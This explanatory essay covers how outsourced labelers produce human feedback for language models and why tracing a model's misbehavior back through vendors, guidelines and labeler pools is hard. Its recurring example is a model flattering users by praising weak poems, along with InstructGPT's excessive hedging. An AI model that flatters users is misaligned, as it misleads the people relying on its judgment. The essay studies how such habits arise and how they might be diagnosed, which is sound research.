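# Outsourced Human Feedback for Language Models and Why Misbehavior Is Hard to Trace Back Through It

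## What human feedback data is and what a trace needs

Human feedback data is a record of what people wrote, preferred or objected to while working with a language model. Developers use it to train the model further. They first train the model on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, to predict what text comes next. The result, called a base model, does little besides continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with a question about the capital of Germany instead of answering. Training on human feedback is a large part of what turns a base model into an assistant.

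Human feedback comes from labelers, who are paid to write, rank, rate or attack model answers. Most do not work for the AI developer. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and found that almost all of those training large language models on feedback relied on crowdworkers. These workers were recruited on open marketplaces such as Upwork or through vendors, which are companies that recruit or manage labelers and sell their work to AI developers. If the finished model misbehaves, someone has to work out whether the purchased feedback is to blame and, if so, which part of it.

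### Three things labelers make

A demonstration is an example answer that a labeler writes for a model to imitate. For the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", the labeler might write four plain sentences about sunlight and air.

A preference label records which of two or more model answers a labeler judged best. Suppose a user pastes in a poem and asks whether it is ready for a magazine. Answer A calls the poem luminous and advises sending it today. Answer B praises the ending but points out two clichés. If the labeler picks A, the label records only that choice, not the reason for it.

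Red-team data consists of prompts that labelers write to provoke bad behavior, the model's answers, and the labelers' ratings of those answers. A labeler might type "I stopped taking my heart pills because I feel fine, tell me I did the right thing" and mark the answer as dangerous if the model congratulates the user.

Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, and the reward model is trained on preference labels. Red-team data has no stage of its own. A safe reply to the heart-pill prompt can serve as a demonstration, a choice between a safe and an unsafe reply is a preference label, and the prompt alone can go into reinforcement learning or a test set. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposed the general scheme as a next step for its model, with labelers looking for the model's worst behavior, labeling what they found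 and adding it to the dataset.

### How the labels reach the model

That model was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Its three-stage training method is still the easiest to understand.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the base model's training on demonstrations. The model is still trained to predict the next word, but the text is now a labeler's answer, so the model becomes more likely to write similar answers. InstructGPT's demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts.

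Next comes the reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Developers fit it to the preference labels with a formula that turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores the gushing verdict on the poem 1.5 and the critical one 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose the gushing answer 73% of the time. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training minimizes −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the labeler actually made. This loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose the gushing answer and 1.31 if they chose the critical one. The less expected choice also moves the scores more, in proportion to 0.73 rather than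 0.27.

Two details of this stage matter for tracing a model's behavior back to its feedback data. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, all reflecting one person's judgment in one sitting. The training data also leaves out information that labelers supply. Lambert notes that some early projects asked labelers for the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced it to a win or loss before training.

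The last stage is reinforcement learning, and no labeler takes part in it. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 customer prompts without any human labels. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point:

reward = r(answer) − β · log[P_new(answer) / P_start(answer)]

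Here P_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, P_start is the probability under the supervised fine-tuned model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The labeler who preferred the gushing verdict therefore influenced the finished model only indirectly. That choice slightly shifted the reward model's scores, which were then used to train the model on thousands of prompts the labeler never saw.

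Training recipes have grown considerably since InstructGPT's three stages. According to Lambert, text from stronger models has largely replaced human-written answers in supervised fine-tuning, while leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive asset. Many developers now run many rounds of training and have added reinforcement learning on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Red-teaming has also changed, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against an automated attacker. An investigator tracing a bad habit today has to consider more possible sources, including human labels, than the InstructGPT team did.

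### Two early projects and what they recorded

For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors on Upwork and through the vendor Scale AI. The researchers checked how often each candidate agreed with them when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, and graded the candidate's replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7. They also asked which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. The soft cutoffs were around 75% agreement and a grade of 6.

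The labelers who passed a screening test and produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a held-out group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. This group's members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The result is a problem for using agreement as a measure of quality. Labelers who share a bias also agree, so if every labeler on a project likes praise, the agreement rate will be high.

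In another experiment, the team split its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labelers whose work they had trained on. Most of what the models learned apparently applied to all the labelers, and a small part was particular to the groups they had trained on. But one research team had selected and instructed all of these labelers, so the gap between two vendors on different continents might be larger.

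An earlier OpenAI project shows more clearly what record-keeping can look like. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using labelers from Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. Recruitment was outsourced, but the labelers worked on a website that the OpenAI team had built. The team gave each labeler a separate profile and could load everything into one central database. It also included the same type of comparison in most batches (sets of items that labelers process and deliver together) to check whether labelers' standards drifted over the months, and found that they stayed roughly constant.

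The project's dataset is public, and OpenAI's notes on the files include a sample record. It contains the labeler's choice, a code for the worker, the batch ("batch9"), a confidence score of 8, and the remark "Unclear what happened" about one summary. These fields are a fair start on provenance, meaning who or what produced a data item, when, under which instructions and through which companies. With a list matching worker codes to vendors and a dated history of the instructions, an investigator could sort the labels by any possible source of a problem.

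Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor, in which the buyer and the vendor agree on instructions and the data then arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. What the buyer knows about the labelers depends on what the vendor sends.

Good records also showed how an early fault can affect later models. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the labels they had gathered so far, so the training data for their fourth still included the 10,790 comparisons behind their first. Models trained against the early reward models also wrote some of the summaries that labelers compared later. A bad early batch could thus have affected the final model through both its labels and these summaries, and deleting the labels would not have removed the summaries' effect.

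### The four levels of a trace

A trace is an investigation that leads from a model's behavior back to the data or reward signal that caused it. (A reward signal is any score that training pushes a model to raise, whether it comes from a reward model, from users or from a fixed rule.) It can stop at any of four levels:

- the reward signal or dataset
- the batch within that dataset
- the guideline, meaning the version of the written instructions that told labelers what counts as a good answer
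- the labeler pool, the group of labelers assigned to the project, usually by one vendor

The levels do not form a strict hierarchy. One guideline may apply to many batches and several pools, and one pool may work under three guidelines in a year.

A model might flatter its users, as some real products have, by telling them that weak poems are luminous and bad business plans are bold. There is a different possible explanation at each level, and each explanation calls for a different fix. The faults in this table are invented.

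| Level | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal or dataset | Users' thumbs-up clicks count toward the reward, and users click more often on praise | Drop the clicks or give them less weight |
| Batch | For one week, labelers judged replies to poems of their own and chose the kinder ones | Remove or relabel that week's work and retrain the reward model |
| Guideline | Version 4 tells labelers to prefer "warm, encouraging" answers | Rewrite the sentence, then relabel what every pool judged under version 4 |
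| Labeler pool | One vendor's labelers lean toward agreeable answers under a neutral guideline | Retrain or rebalance the pool and have others redo a sample of its work |

Each of these is plausible. Lambert mentions that, because of flattery, it is an open question in the field whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. He also counts flattery among the biases that labelers bring and that the labeling criteria often fail to anticipate, which would put the fault in the pool of labelers.

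A repair at the wrong level wastes money and can do harm. A new guideline may change little if the problem is the labeler pool, and replacing the pool when the problem is the guideline removes people who did as they were told and brings in others who will do the same. Discarding labels has a downside even when some labelers are worse than others. Stiennon and colleagues left out the workers who agreed least with the researchers, and their reward model did not improve.

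A shortcut is to penalize the flattery directly. Developers can build a detector that gives each answer a flattery score f and train the model on r − λf, where λ sets the size of the penalty. With a decent detector the flattery will probably fall, and this may be the right first step for a product that is misleading people today. But the drop would not help identify the cause. The penalty acts on the model's answers, downstream of all four levels, so flattery would fall whether it came from the thumbs-up clicks, the careless week, version 4 or the agreeable pool.

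Detecting compliments also leaves the cause in place. The reward model still scores the gushing verdict above the critical one, and labelers working under version 4 will keep producing labels like the old ones. A detector of compliments also can't catch other behavior that the sentence about warmth encouraged, perhaps a reluctance to correct users' factual mistakes.

### Three kinds of opacity

Three different obstacles can stop a trace, and public discussion tends to run them together as "lack of transparency".

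Developers keep some records from the public. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but it does not name the platforms. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form for European regulation, states that "OpenAI and our vendors create data to help our models improve", without naming the vendors or giving amounts. In the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI listed information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among its sources, but the corresponding passage for GPT-6 Astra mentions only "diverse datasets". As of late 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data along with the methods of collecting it. These omissions block journalists,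 regulators and outside researchers, but not necessarily an engineer inside the lab, who may have every file.

Other records are hidden from the lab itself. A vendor might move a project from one office to another halfway through a month without changing the format of the delivered files, or a labeler might paste both verdicts on the poem into a chatbot and copy its choice. The lab receives "A over B" either way. The vendor may know about the office move, and perhaps only the labeler knows about the chatbot. Publishing everything the lab holds would not reveal either fact.

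Finally, some causes stay hidden even with full records. The most common reason is confounding, when two possible causes always occur together in the data, so nobody can separate their effects. Suppose a new vendor's labelers started work in the same week that version 4 of the guideline took effect, and nobody else ever used version 4. From that week on, labelers chose flattering responses more often. Even if the records include the labeler and date for every label, they can't show whether the guideline or the new labelers caused the increase. Somebody would have to collect new labels, either from the old labelers under the new guideline or from the new labelers under the old one.

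InstructGPT is a real case of roughly this sort. The model hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came partly from their own instruction to reward "epistemic humility", which labelers may have applied by favoring answers that hedged. They had written the guideline, chosen the labelers and answered their questions in a shared chat room, so few teams have worked more closely with their data. Yet they offered the explanation only as a suspicion, and wrote that the exact effect of different instructions on the labels and the model needed more study. They had also changed the instructions during the project, and to save money they had sent most comparisons to a single labeler, so they could rarely compare two people's judgments of the same answers.

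## Mapping the companies between a lab and its labelers

The InstructGPT researchers shared a chat room with their labelers. On a larger project, several companies may separate the researchers from the labelers, and the two groups may not know each other's identities. Someone investigating why a model flatters users therefore has to find out who handled the data before asking what went wrong with it. A map of the supply chain shows which companies might hold records and where the labeler pool or the guideline could have changed without the lab noticing, though it won't identify the fault.

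### Drawing one chain

The map should cover a single project rather than a whole lab, because a large lab buys from many vendors at once, and one vendor may run several projects for it, each with its own people and instructions. For example, to trace the preference labels that favored the gushing verdict on the poem over the critical one, an investigator starts with that dataset and works back through everyone who handled it, noting what each party passed on and what it withheld.

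A long chain runs from the lab to a main vendor, then to a subcontractor or a platform the vendor owns, then to a team lead or reviewer, and finally to the labeler. Many chains are shorter. The table shows a plausible pattern, but real projects may differ from it in some details.

| Handover | What passes down | What may stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| Lab to main vendor | Prompts and model answers, the guideline, a price | What the data will train, and which other vendors do the same work |
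| Main vendor to its platform or a subcontractor | The task under a codename, the guideline (perhaps rewritten), part of the money | The lab's name and the contract price |
| Platform to team lead or reviewer | Deadlines, targets, a checklist for reviews | The lab's reasons for a rule |
| Team lead to labeler | Single tasks, the guideline, answers to questions, pay | The lab's name, the purpose, other labelers' judgments |

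The labels then travel back up the same route and can lose information. A team lead may know which labeler was confused, and the platform may know how long she spent on each item. But the lab gets a file with a code number and a choice. If a reviewer overrules a label, the lab may see only the corrected version.

Guidelines need particular care because they can change between the lab and the labelers. Suppose the lab writes twenty pages of rules, including "do not flatter the user". The vendor condenses them into a short training course, and a team lead, asked about a borderline case, replies "if in doubt, pick the friendlier one". The lab, the vendor and the team lead have now all helped set the standard, but the lab's files contain only its own guidelines.

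### How much outsiders can map

An investigator inside a lab can start with the invoices, but outsiders have to start with newspapers, court filings and trade unions. SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches multinational companies, did this in March 2026. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* cites a business database that lists almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labeling. SOMO's own search found at least 30 that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. It linked 18 vendors to Amazon and 15 each to Google and Microsoft.

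The mapping uses only public information, and Silva says it is likely incomplete. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta all refused to disclose which labeling services they used. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the five companies SOMO covered.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have 48 links between them to a list of 30 vendors, so at least nine vendors must serve more than one of the three. Competing labs may therefore be buying judgments from the same people. If several chatbots share a habit, it could come from one vendor's labelers, but it could also come from similar guidelines or from training on similar web text, and the map isn't enough to tell which.

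A link on such a map is also weak evidence about any particular model. Silva mentions workers in the Philippines who labeled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI. Their work links Google to Scale, but it has nothing to do with a chatbot's behavior. A vendor's headquarters also may not show where its labelers work. Twenty of the 30 vendors are based in the United States, while much of the labor takes place in poorer countries.

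Some chains include another layer owned by the technology company itself. Microsoft hosts a crowdwork platform, the Universal Human Relevance System, which connects to vendors such as Appen and Clickworker. Google offers its cloud customers human evaluation through Labelbox, which runs the labeling platform Alignerr. A customer who orders labels this way might use Google's website, pay for Labelbox's service and receive labels from people who think of themselves as working for Alignerr.

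### Sama's labelers in Kenya

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes one early chain in unusual detail, drawing on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four employees of Sama, a San Francisco company with labelers in Kenya. In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000. Sama's labelers read and labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector of toxic text, which it added to ChatGPT and also used to help remove such text from training data.

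A labeling mistake could have caused the system to block a harmless message or miss a harmful one, or could have left a gap in a later model's training data. This detector was not a reward model, so an investigator who looked only at preference labels would have overlooked the project.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. According to Perrigo, the labelers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 and said the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits, team leaders and quality analysts (senior labelers who checked the work of junior ones).

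The two sides also disagree about speed, which matters more for tracing misbehavior. Three employees said Sama expected 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. That works out to roughly two to four minutes a passage by the employees' account and nearly eight by Sama's. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, which takes an average adult more than four minutes to read. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. If so, how carefully people read its data depended on a decision by another company.

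Sama divided about three dozen workers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, which confounded team with topic. If the hate-speech labels had turned out too lenient, nobody could have told from the labels alone whether that team was lenient or hate speech was harder to judge. Rotating a few people between teams would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

The documents also include a question that a labeler asked OpenAI's researchers in March 2022. She was reading a story in which a character's consent became ambiguous, and she asked whether to label it as sexual violence. Perrigo found no reply in the document, and OpenAI declined to comment. She probably applied whatever she decided to the next ambiguous story, and a colleague may have decided differently.

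A second project failed over its instructions. In February 2022, Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama said OpenAI sent additional instructions covering some illegal categories only after the work had started. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and it had never wanted the illegal material. Sama dismissed the staff who had handled the request without proper vetting, and within weeks canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Even with only one vendor between the lab and the labelers, the two companies disagreed about what the instructions had meant.

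### Scale AI and its platforms

Scale AI owns the separately branded platforms Remotasks and Outlier, and labelers sign up with them rather than with Scale. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) begins with Carla McCanna, a journalism graduate who got a message from an Outlier recruiter and had never heard of the company.

The chain for such work therefore runs from OpenAI or Meta to Scale, then to Outlier, then to the labeler. Scale may appear on the lab's invoice and Outlier on the labeler's payslip, so an investigator must first match the company names. Only Scale is sure to know both names, so a lab that stops working with Scale may lose its easiest way of connecting a delivered file to the people who produced it.

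The platforms can also differ in who does the work and on what terms. In a reply to SOMO, Scale described Remotasks workers as independent contractors who choose their hours and earn money by the task. Paying by the task rewards speed, although Scale says its safeguards keep earnings at or above the local minimum wage. Metz (2025) explains in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* that Scale has also recruited better-paid people with doctorates and nursing degrees. "Labeled by Scale" could therefore mean that a nurse judged medical advice or that a part-time worker compared two emails on a phone. Knowing the platform and project helps much more in tracing misbehavior than knowing the vendor's name.

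### GlobalLogic's raters for Gemini

The public knows less about GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Its workers rated and improved answers from Google's Gemini models and the AI-generated features in Google Search. Silva cites media reports from September 2025 that some of these workers lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions.

This establishes the lab, the vendor and the kind of work. It doesn't show who wrote the raters' daily instructions, who reviewed their work or whether GlobalLogic used subcontractors, though Google presumably knows more.

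A list of vendors would miss the change that the dismissals point to. When part of a labeler pool leaves, the people applying the guideline change, even though the vendor, the project and the guideline can stay the same. Those who leave after a dispute are also not a random sample, since they may have been the ones who argued about unclear rules or refused to rush. If the labels favored flattery more that month, the investigator would need start and end dates for individual labelers to connect the increase to the departures.

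### Project Lily and Mercor

The most recent of these chains deals directly with flattery. Under the codename Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and judge the chatbot's replies, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked guides, chat channels and prompts.

In each task, the labeler reads a real user's prompt, which may include the whole conversation, and summarizes what the user seems to want. The labeler then rates and critiques a set of replies that ChatGPT generated.

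The summary is useful for tracing why a labeler gave a rating. Suppose a labeler rates the gushing verdict on the poem highly. If the summary reads "wants encouragement before a reading tonight", the rating reflects a judgment about the user. If it reads "wants to know whether the poem is ready to publish", the labeler probably likes praise or misapplied the guideline. An ordinary preference label can't distinguish these cases. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it keeps the summaries and critiques with the ratings once training begins.

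Internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop describing itself as if it were human. But one guide also calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Both instructions are reasonable, but someone has to decide where warmth becomes flattery, and hundreds of contractors will decide in slightly different ways. If a model flatters after this training, it might have learned to do so from labelers who gave more weight to the word "warm", or it might equally have flattered before, with Lily only partly correcting it.

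Labelers choose their own tasks from a dashboard, which makes their ratings harder to compare. Someone who likes poetry may choose poetry tasks and also rate poems more leniently. That person's ratings would look generous next to a colleague's, but part of the difference would come from the conversations each had chosen.

Lily's labelers do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's "memories", which can include what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live. OpenAI runs conversations through a model that removes personal information, and acknowledges that this model can remove too much or too little. If it removes a detail that a reply depends on, the labeler may mistake the reply for a fabrication and mark it down.

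Other labs have similar programs. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Anthropic uses human review for users who have switched on the relevant setting, after removing account identifiers, and that Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some chats.

In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), three contractors described their work on various OpenAI projects. Two of them worked for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, so Mercor is a likely but not confirmed vendor for Lily. An internal document mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors. Some contractors review the others' work and watch for chatbot use, and Mercor removes people from projects for using chatbots.

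In the likely chain, OpenAI writes or approves the guide, Mercor hires the contractors, reviewers check some of their work, and the ratings return to OpenAI. The number of reviews can vary by project. One OpenAI project managed by another vendor, Handshake, has two rounds of review at Handshake and a third at OpenAI. Each review may catch errors, but it also adds a person whose taste could have shaped the final label.

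### A chain for prompts that make models fail

Red-team data comes through similar companies, such as the unnamed platforms that Anthropic uses for adversarial testing. Mercor's workers have described one chain of companies for a related product, which they call "stumpers". These are prompts that make a model fail at professional work rather than say something dangerous.

In the more elaborate version, one team of lawyers, consultants or bankers spends days role-playing a business. They write the emails, meeting notes and forecasts that, for example, a mining company would produce while deciding whether to build data centers. A second team uses these documents to look for requests that the model gets wrong, then writes an ideal answer and a rubric, which is a checklist for grading answers. The workers don't know which lab is paying and can only guess how many teams like theirs exist.

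If a model trained on this data later misbehaved, either team could be the cause. The first might have filled the imaginary company's email with flattering memos to the boss, or the second might have written a rubric that gave a point for a "positive tone". If the record credited the finished item only to its last author, an investigator would go to the wrong people for about half of the problems.

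The map should also include pay and deadlines. One retail expert who wrote stumpers had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. A prompt written under the three-and-a-half-hour limit probably differed from one written under the eight-hour limit, though both might carry the same project name.

### When the vendor changes

A map of the chain is accurate only for a time, and the largest change so far began in June 2025. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. This meant a competitor might learn what Scale's other customers were working on. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, and Reuters reported that Google planned to leave too. Silva cites reports that Google wanted to hide its strategy and data from Meta, and that it had accounted for about $150 million of Scale's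 revenue.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company had already been winding down its use of Scale before the deal. Over the previous six to twelve months, OpenAI had found that it needed more specialized expertise, and a person familiar with the matter said that it relied increasingly on newer vendors such as Mercor. Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data by then.

A gradual move between vendors may be harder to trace through than a sudden one. Suppose flattery in the labels rose slowly through the first half of 2025. New labelers arrived during those months, but OpenAI was also moving toward models that reason at length and carry out tasks, which required new kinds of prompts and presumably new guidelines. Because these changes overlap, it would be hard to tell which one caused the rise. The best protection is to have the old and new vendors label the same items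 under the same guideline for a few weeks before the handover. That costs money just when the lab is trying to leave the old vendor, and a lab that distrusts that vendor may not want to send it anything.

Gemini's labeling work has been through several such handovers. Appen's workers helped train the model until 2024, when Google ended the contract and said the work would go to new suppliers. Google accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue at the time, so losing the contract would have disrupted Appen's other projects too.

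A security failure can end a project suddenly. In spring 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services, and used it to steal credentials. Nolan (2026) reported on April 2, in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that Mercor had confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected. Mercor's customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Reports that the attackers had obtained customers' datasets were unconfirmed.

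Meta indefinitely paused its work with Mercor after a breach, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The article dates the attack to March 27 and lists labeling protocols and training strategies among the secrets that may have leaked. If they did leak, criminals may now have guidelines that no regulator or outside researcher has seen.

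Because of the pause, Meta's data from Mercor has a sharp break that OpenAI's may not have. An investigator at Meta could compare labels from before and after the break, but whoever took over the work also started that week, which could explain some of the difference.

A project can also continue under a new name. In November 2025 Mercor ended Musen, a Meta project with around 5,000 workers on which some contractors ranked answers from different models, and invited people to a new project called Nova. Two people who received the offer told Business Insider that the work looked similar. The pay had fallen from $21 an hour to $16. Musen and Nova might look like separate labeler pools in a database, even though many of the same people may have continued the same task, probably with less patience after the pay cut.

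Labelers also move between platforms. Longreads (2026) quotes the screenwriter Ruth Fowler, whom four platforms hired and fired on seven projects between February and April 2026. A lab that bought from two of those platforms could easily have received her judgments under two worker codes and counted them as two independent opinions. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account of such work, a project planned for two months stopped after two weeks, and its chat channels and documents disappeared within a couple of hours.

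### Why labs outsource and keep quiet about it

Speed is the most obvious reason to outsource. A lab that needs 5,000 people in October and none in December has little reason to employ them, and vendors sell this flexibility. Amazon advertises access to more than 500,000 contractors at any hour through its Mechanical Turk platform. Vendors also find expertise that a lab would struggle to recruit. As models improved, OpenAI wanted fewer people to tag pictures and more who could judge a legal memo.

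The reasons for secrecy are partly commercial. Competitors could learn what a lab is trying to fix from its guidelines, and what it plans to sell next from its task lists. Documents are hard to keep private after thousands of temporary workers have seen them, so vendors use codenames and call the lab "the client". Google's reported motive for leaving Scale suggests labs take this risk seriously.

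Privacy is another reason to withhold identities. The Mercor breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers, and Scale has also had worker files exposed. A lab can't leak labelers' real names if it never receives them. Withholding ChatGPT usernames from labelers protects users in the same way.

Silva argues that large technology companies also benefit from having vendors between themselves and the workers, because they can set prices and deadlines while disclaiming responsibility for the results. Google and Meta have denied in court that they were responsible as employers, pointing to their vendors. After the Sama project, OpenAI said that Sama had been responsible for pay and mental health care. Defenders can reply that the companies do set rules for suppliers. Amazon has supply chain standards, Google has guidelines for buying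 data work, and Microsoft has assessed the human rights risks in its AI supply chain. But outsiders can hardly check whether anyone follows those rules without knowing who the vendors are.

The critics mainly object to wages and working conditions, and their criticism holds even if no one built the system to hide bad data. But the distance between a company and its labelers also makes a model's misbehavior harder to trace back to the feedback. A company that leaves breaks, targets and staffing to a vendor may never learn that labelers had two minutes for a passage that needed five.

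Vendors could keep much of this secret and still maintain good provenance. A vendor can withhold workers' names and still give each person a permanent code, as OpenAI's summarization dataset did. It can tell the lab about subcontractors and changes to review or pay without publishing them. A contract could require all of this, and require a departing vendor to hand over its project records. Trade secrets are a fair reason to withhold a guideline from a competitor, but the lab should still be able to find out which version of its own guideline a labeler was using.

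## Finding out which records survive

A map of the supply chain shows an investigator which companies to ask about a suspicious label. Their answers will depend on what they recorded at the time and whether anyone can still match those records to the label in the lab's file.

For each item, a trace needs eight fields:

- a pseudonymous labeler ID, which is a code that stands for one person and stays the same over time
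- the vendor and any subcontractor
- the version of the guideline the labeler was using, which may not be the newest one
- the batch, and the date on which the labeler did the work
- the tools the project allowed, such as a search engine, a grammar checker or a chatbot
- the time the labeler spent on the item
- any edits by a reviewer, with a code for the reviewer
- the original label, from before any correction

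OpenAI's summarization project was already recording some of these in 2020. If a reviewer's edit was noted but the original label wasn't kept, an investigator can still work out the original from the final choice when the label was a choice between two answers. The note isn't enough to recover an original score from 1 to 7 or the original text of a rewritten demonstration.

### One label on its way to the lab

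Suppose a labeler named Nora compares the two verdicts on the poem and prefers answer B, the critical one. A reviewer overrules her because a new version of the guideline asks for warmth, so the lab receives a preference for answer A, the gushing one. The details in this table are invented.

| Field | What happened | What goes wrong | What the lab receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler ID | Nora has code 4471 at the subcontractor | Unlinked: the main vendor issues its own codes and keeps no list matching the two | Code V-0093 |
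| Vendor and subcontractor | The subcontractor did the work | Lost: the main vendor delivers everything under its own name | The main vendor's name |
| Guideline version | Nora used version 3, the reviewer version 4 | Overwritten: the shared document shows only the newest text | Version 4 |
| Batch and date | Batch 12, Tuesday, April 14 | Overwritten: the export replaces the work date with the delivery date | Batch 12, Friday, April 17 |
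| Tools allowed | Grammar checker yes, chatbot no | Lost: the rule was in a chat channel that closed with the project | Nothing |
| Time spent | 95 seconds | Unlinked: the payroll system has it, but sorted by payment rather than by item | Nothing |
| Reviewer edits | Reviewer 12 changed B to A | Unlinked: the edit stays in the subcontractor's review log | Nothing |
| Original label | B | Overwritten: the correction replaces it in the database | A |

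Nobody cheated, and each step probably saved someone some trouble. But an investigator at the lab would see a record of labeler V-0093 choosing flattery under version 4, and might reasonably suspect that labeler, Nora, of being too agreeable. Nora had actually chosen the critical verdict. The flattery came from the reviewer, or from the guideline the reviewer was applying, and retraining Nora would change neither.

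Unlinked records are the most promising to pursue. If the review log and the payroll system both have an entry for Tuesday at 10:42, someone can match them by time and learn that Nora chose B. Overwritten text may survive in a backup or a document's edit history. A lost rule may survive only in people's memories. Nora might well remember that the project banned chatbots, though she is unlikely to remember one poem among thousands.

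A lab can check all this before anything goes wrong by picking 50 old labels at random and asking the vendor to fill in the eight fields for each, with the underlying records as proof. If all 50 are complete, incomplete records probably make up less than about 6% of the total. (If the true share were 6%, the chance of drawing 50 complete ones would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%.) A sample this small could easily miss a single bad batch, so it is safer to draw some labels from every vendor and every month.

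### Scale AI's open documents

Outsiders rarely see how a vendor keeps its working records, but in June 2025 Business Insider found 85 Google Docs from Scale AI, totaling thousands of pages, that anyone with the link could open. Scale used such documents to manage projects for Google, Meta and xAI, and strangers could edit some of them, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025).

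The files included at least seven confidential manuals for Google, which described weaknesses in its Bard chatbot and gave contractors instructions for addressing them. Spreadsheets listed contractors' personal Gmail addresses next to labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "move all cheating taskers". Another sheet listed nearly 1,000 contractors whom Scale had "mistakenly banned".

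Scale said it was investigating thoroughly, had stopped users from publicly sharing documents from its systems, and remained committed to protecting confidential information. These documents were everyday working files, and Scale may also have had a well-kept database behind them.

Even so, an investigator would want to see those spreadsheets. If the labels that favored flattery came mostly from people on the "cheating" list, that would be a strong lead. To check, the investigator would have to match Gmail addresses to the worker codes in the delivered files, which is possible only if Scale kept a list connecting them. The investigator would also have to treat the "cheating" flag with suspicion, because nearly 1,000 bans were mistaken. A lab that deleted each banned person's labels would have discarded good labels and might have unknowingly changed the mix of preferences in its data.

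A manual that strangers can edit is also poor evidence of what labelers read on a given day. Google Docs keeps an edit history, so someone with the right access could probably reconstruct an earlier version, but only while the document exists. The history also doesn't show which labelers had read a change. It is safer to save each version as a numbered file that can't be edited and attach that number to every label.

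### Why the labeler ID matters

If a lab could require only one of the eight fields, the labeler ID would be a good choice, because a few people can give most of a project's feedback. In an early Anthropic dataset, about 20 people gave 80% of the feedback. For WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI model that searched the web to answer questions, the five most active people gave half.

One way to express this concentration is as an effective number of labelers:

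N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Here s₁ is the share of the labels that came from the first labeler, s₂ the share from the second, and so on. If 100 people each do 1% of the work, N is 100. In the Anthropic dataset, the busiest 20 people averaged 4% each, so N can't be higher than 1 / (20 × 0.04²), or about 31, however many others shared the rest. For WebGPT the limit is 20. Such a dataset is about as varied in its sources as one to which 20 or 30 people contributed equally, no matter how many comparisons it contains.

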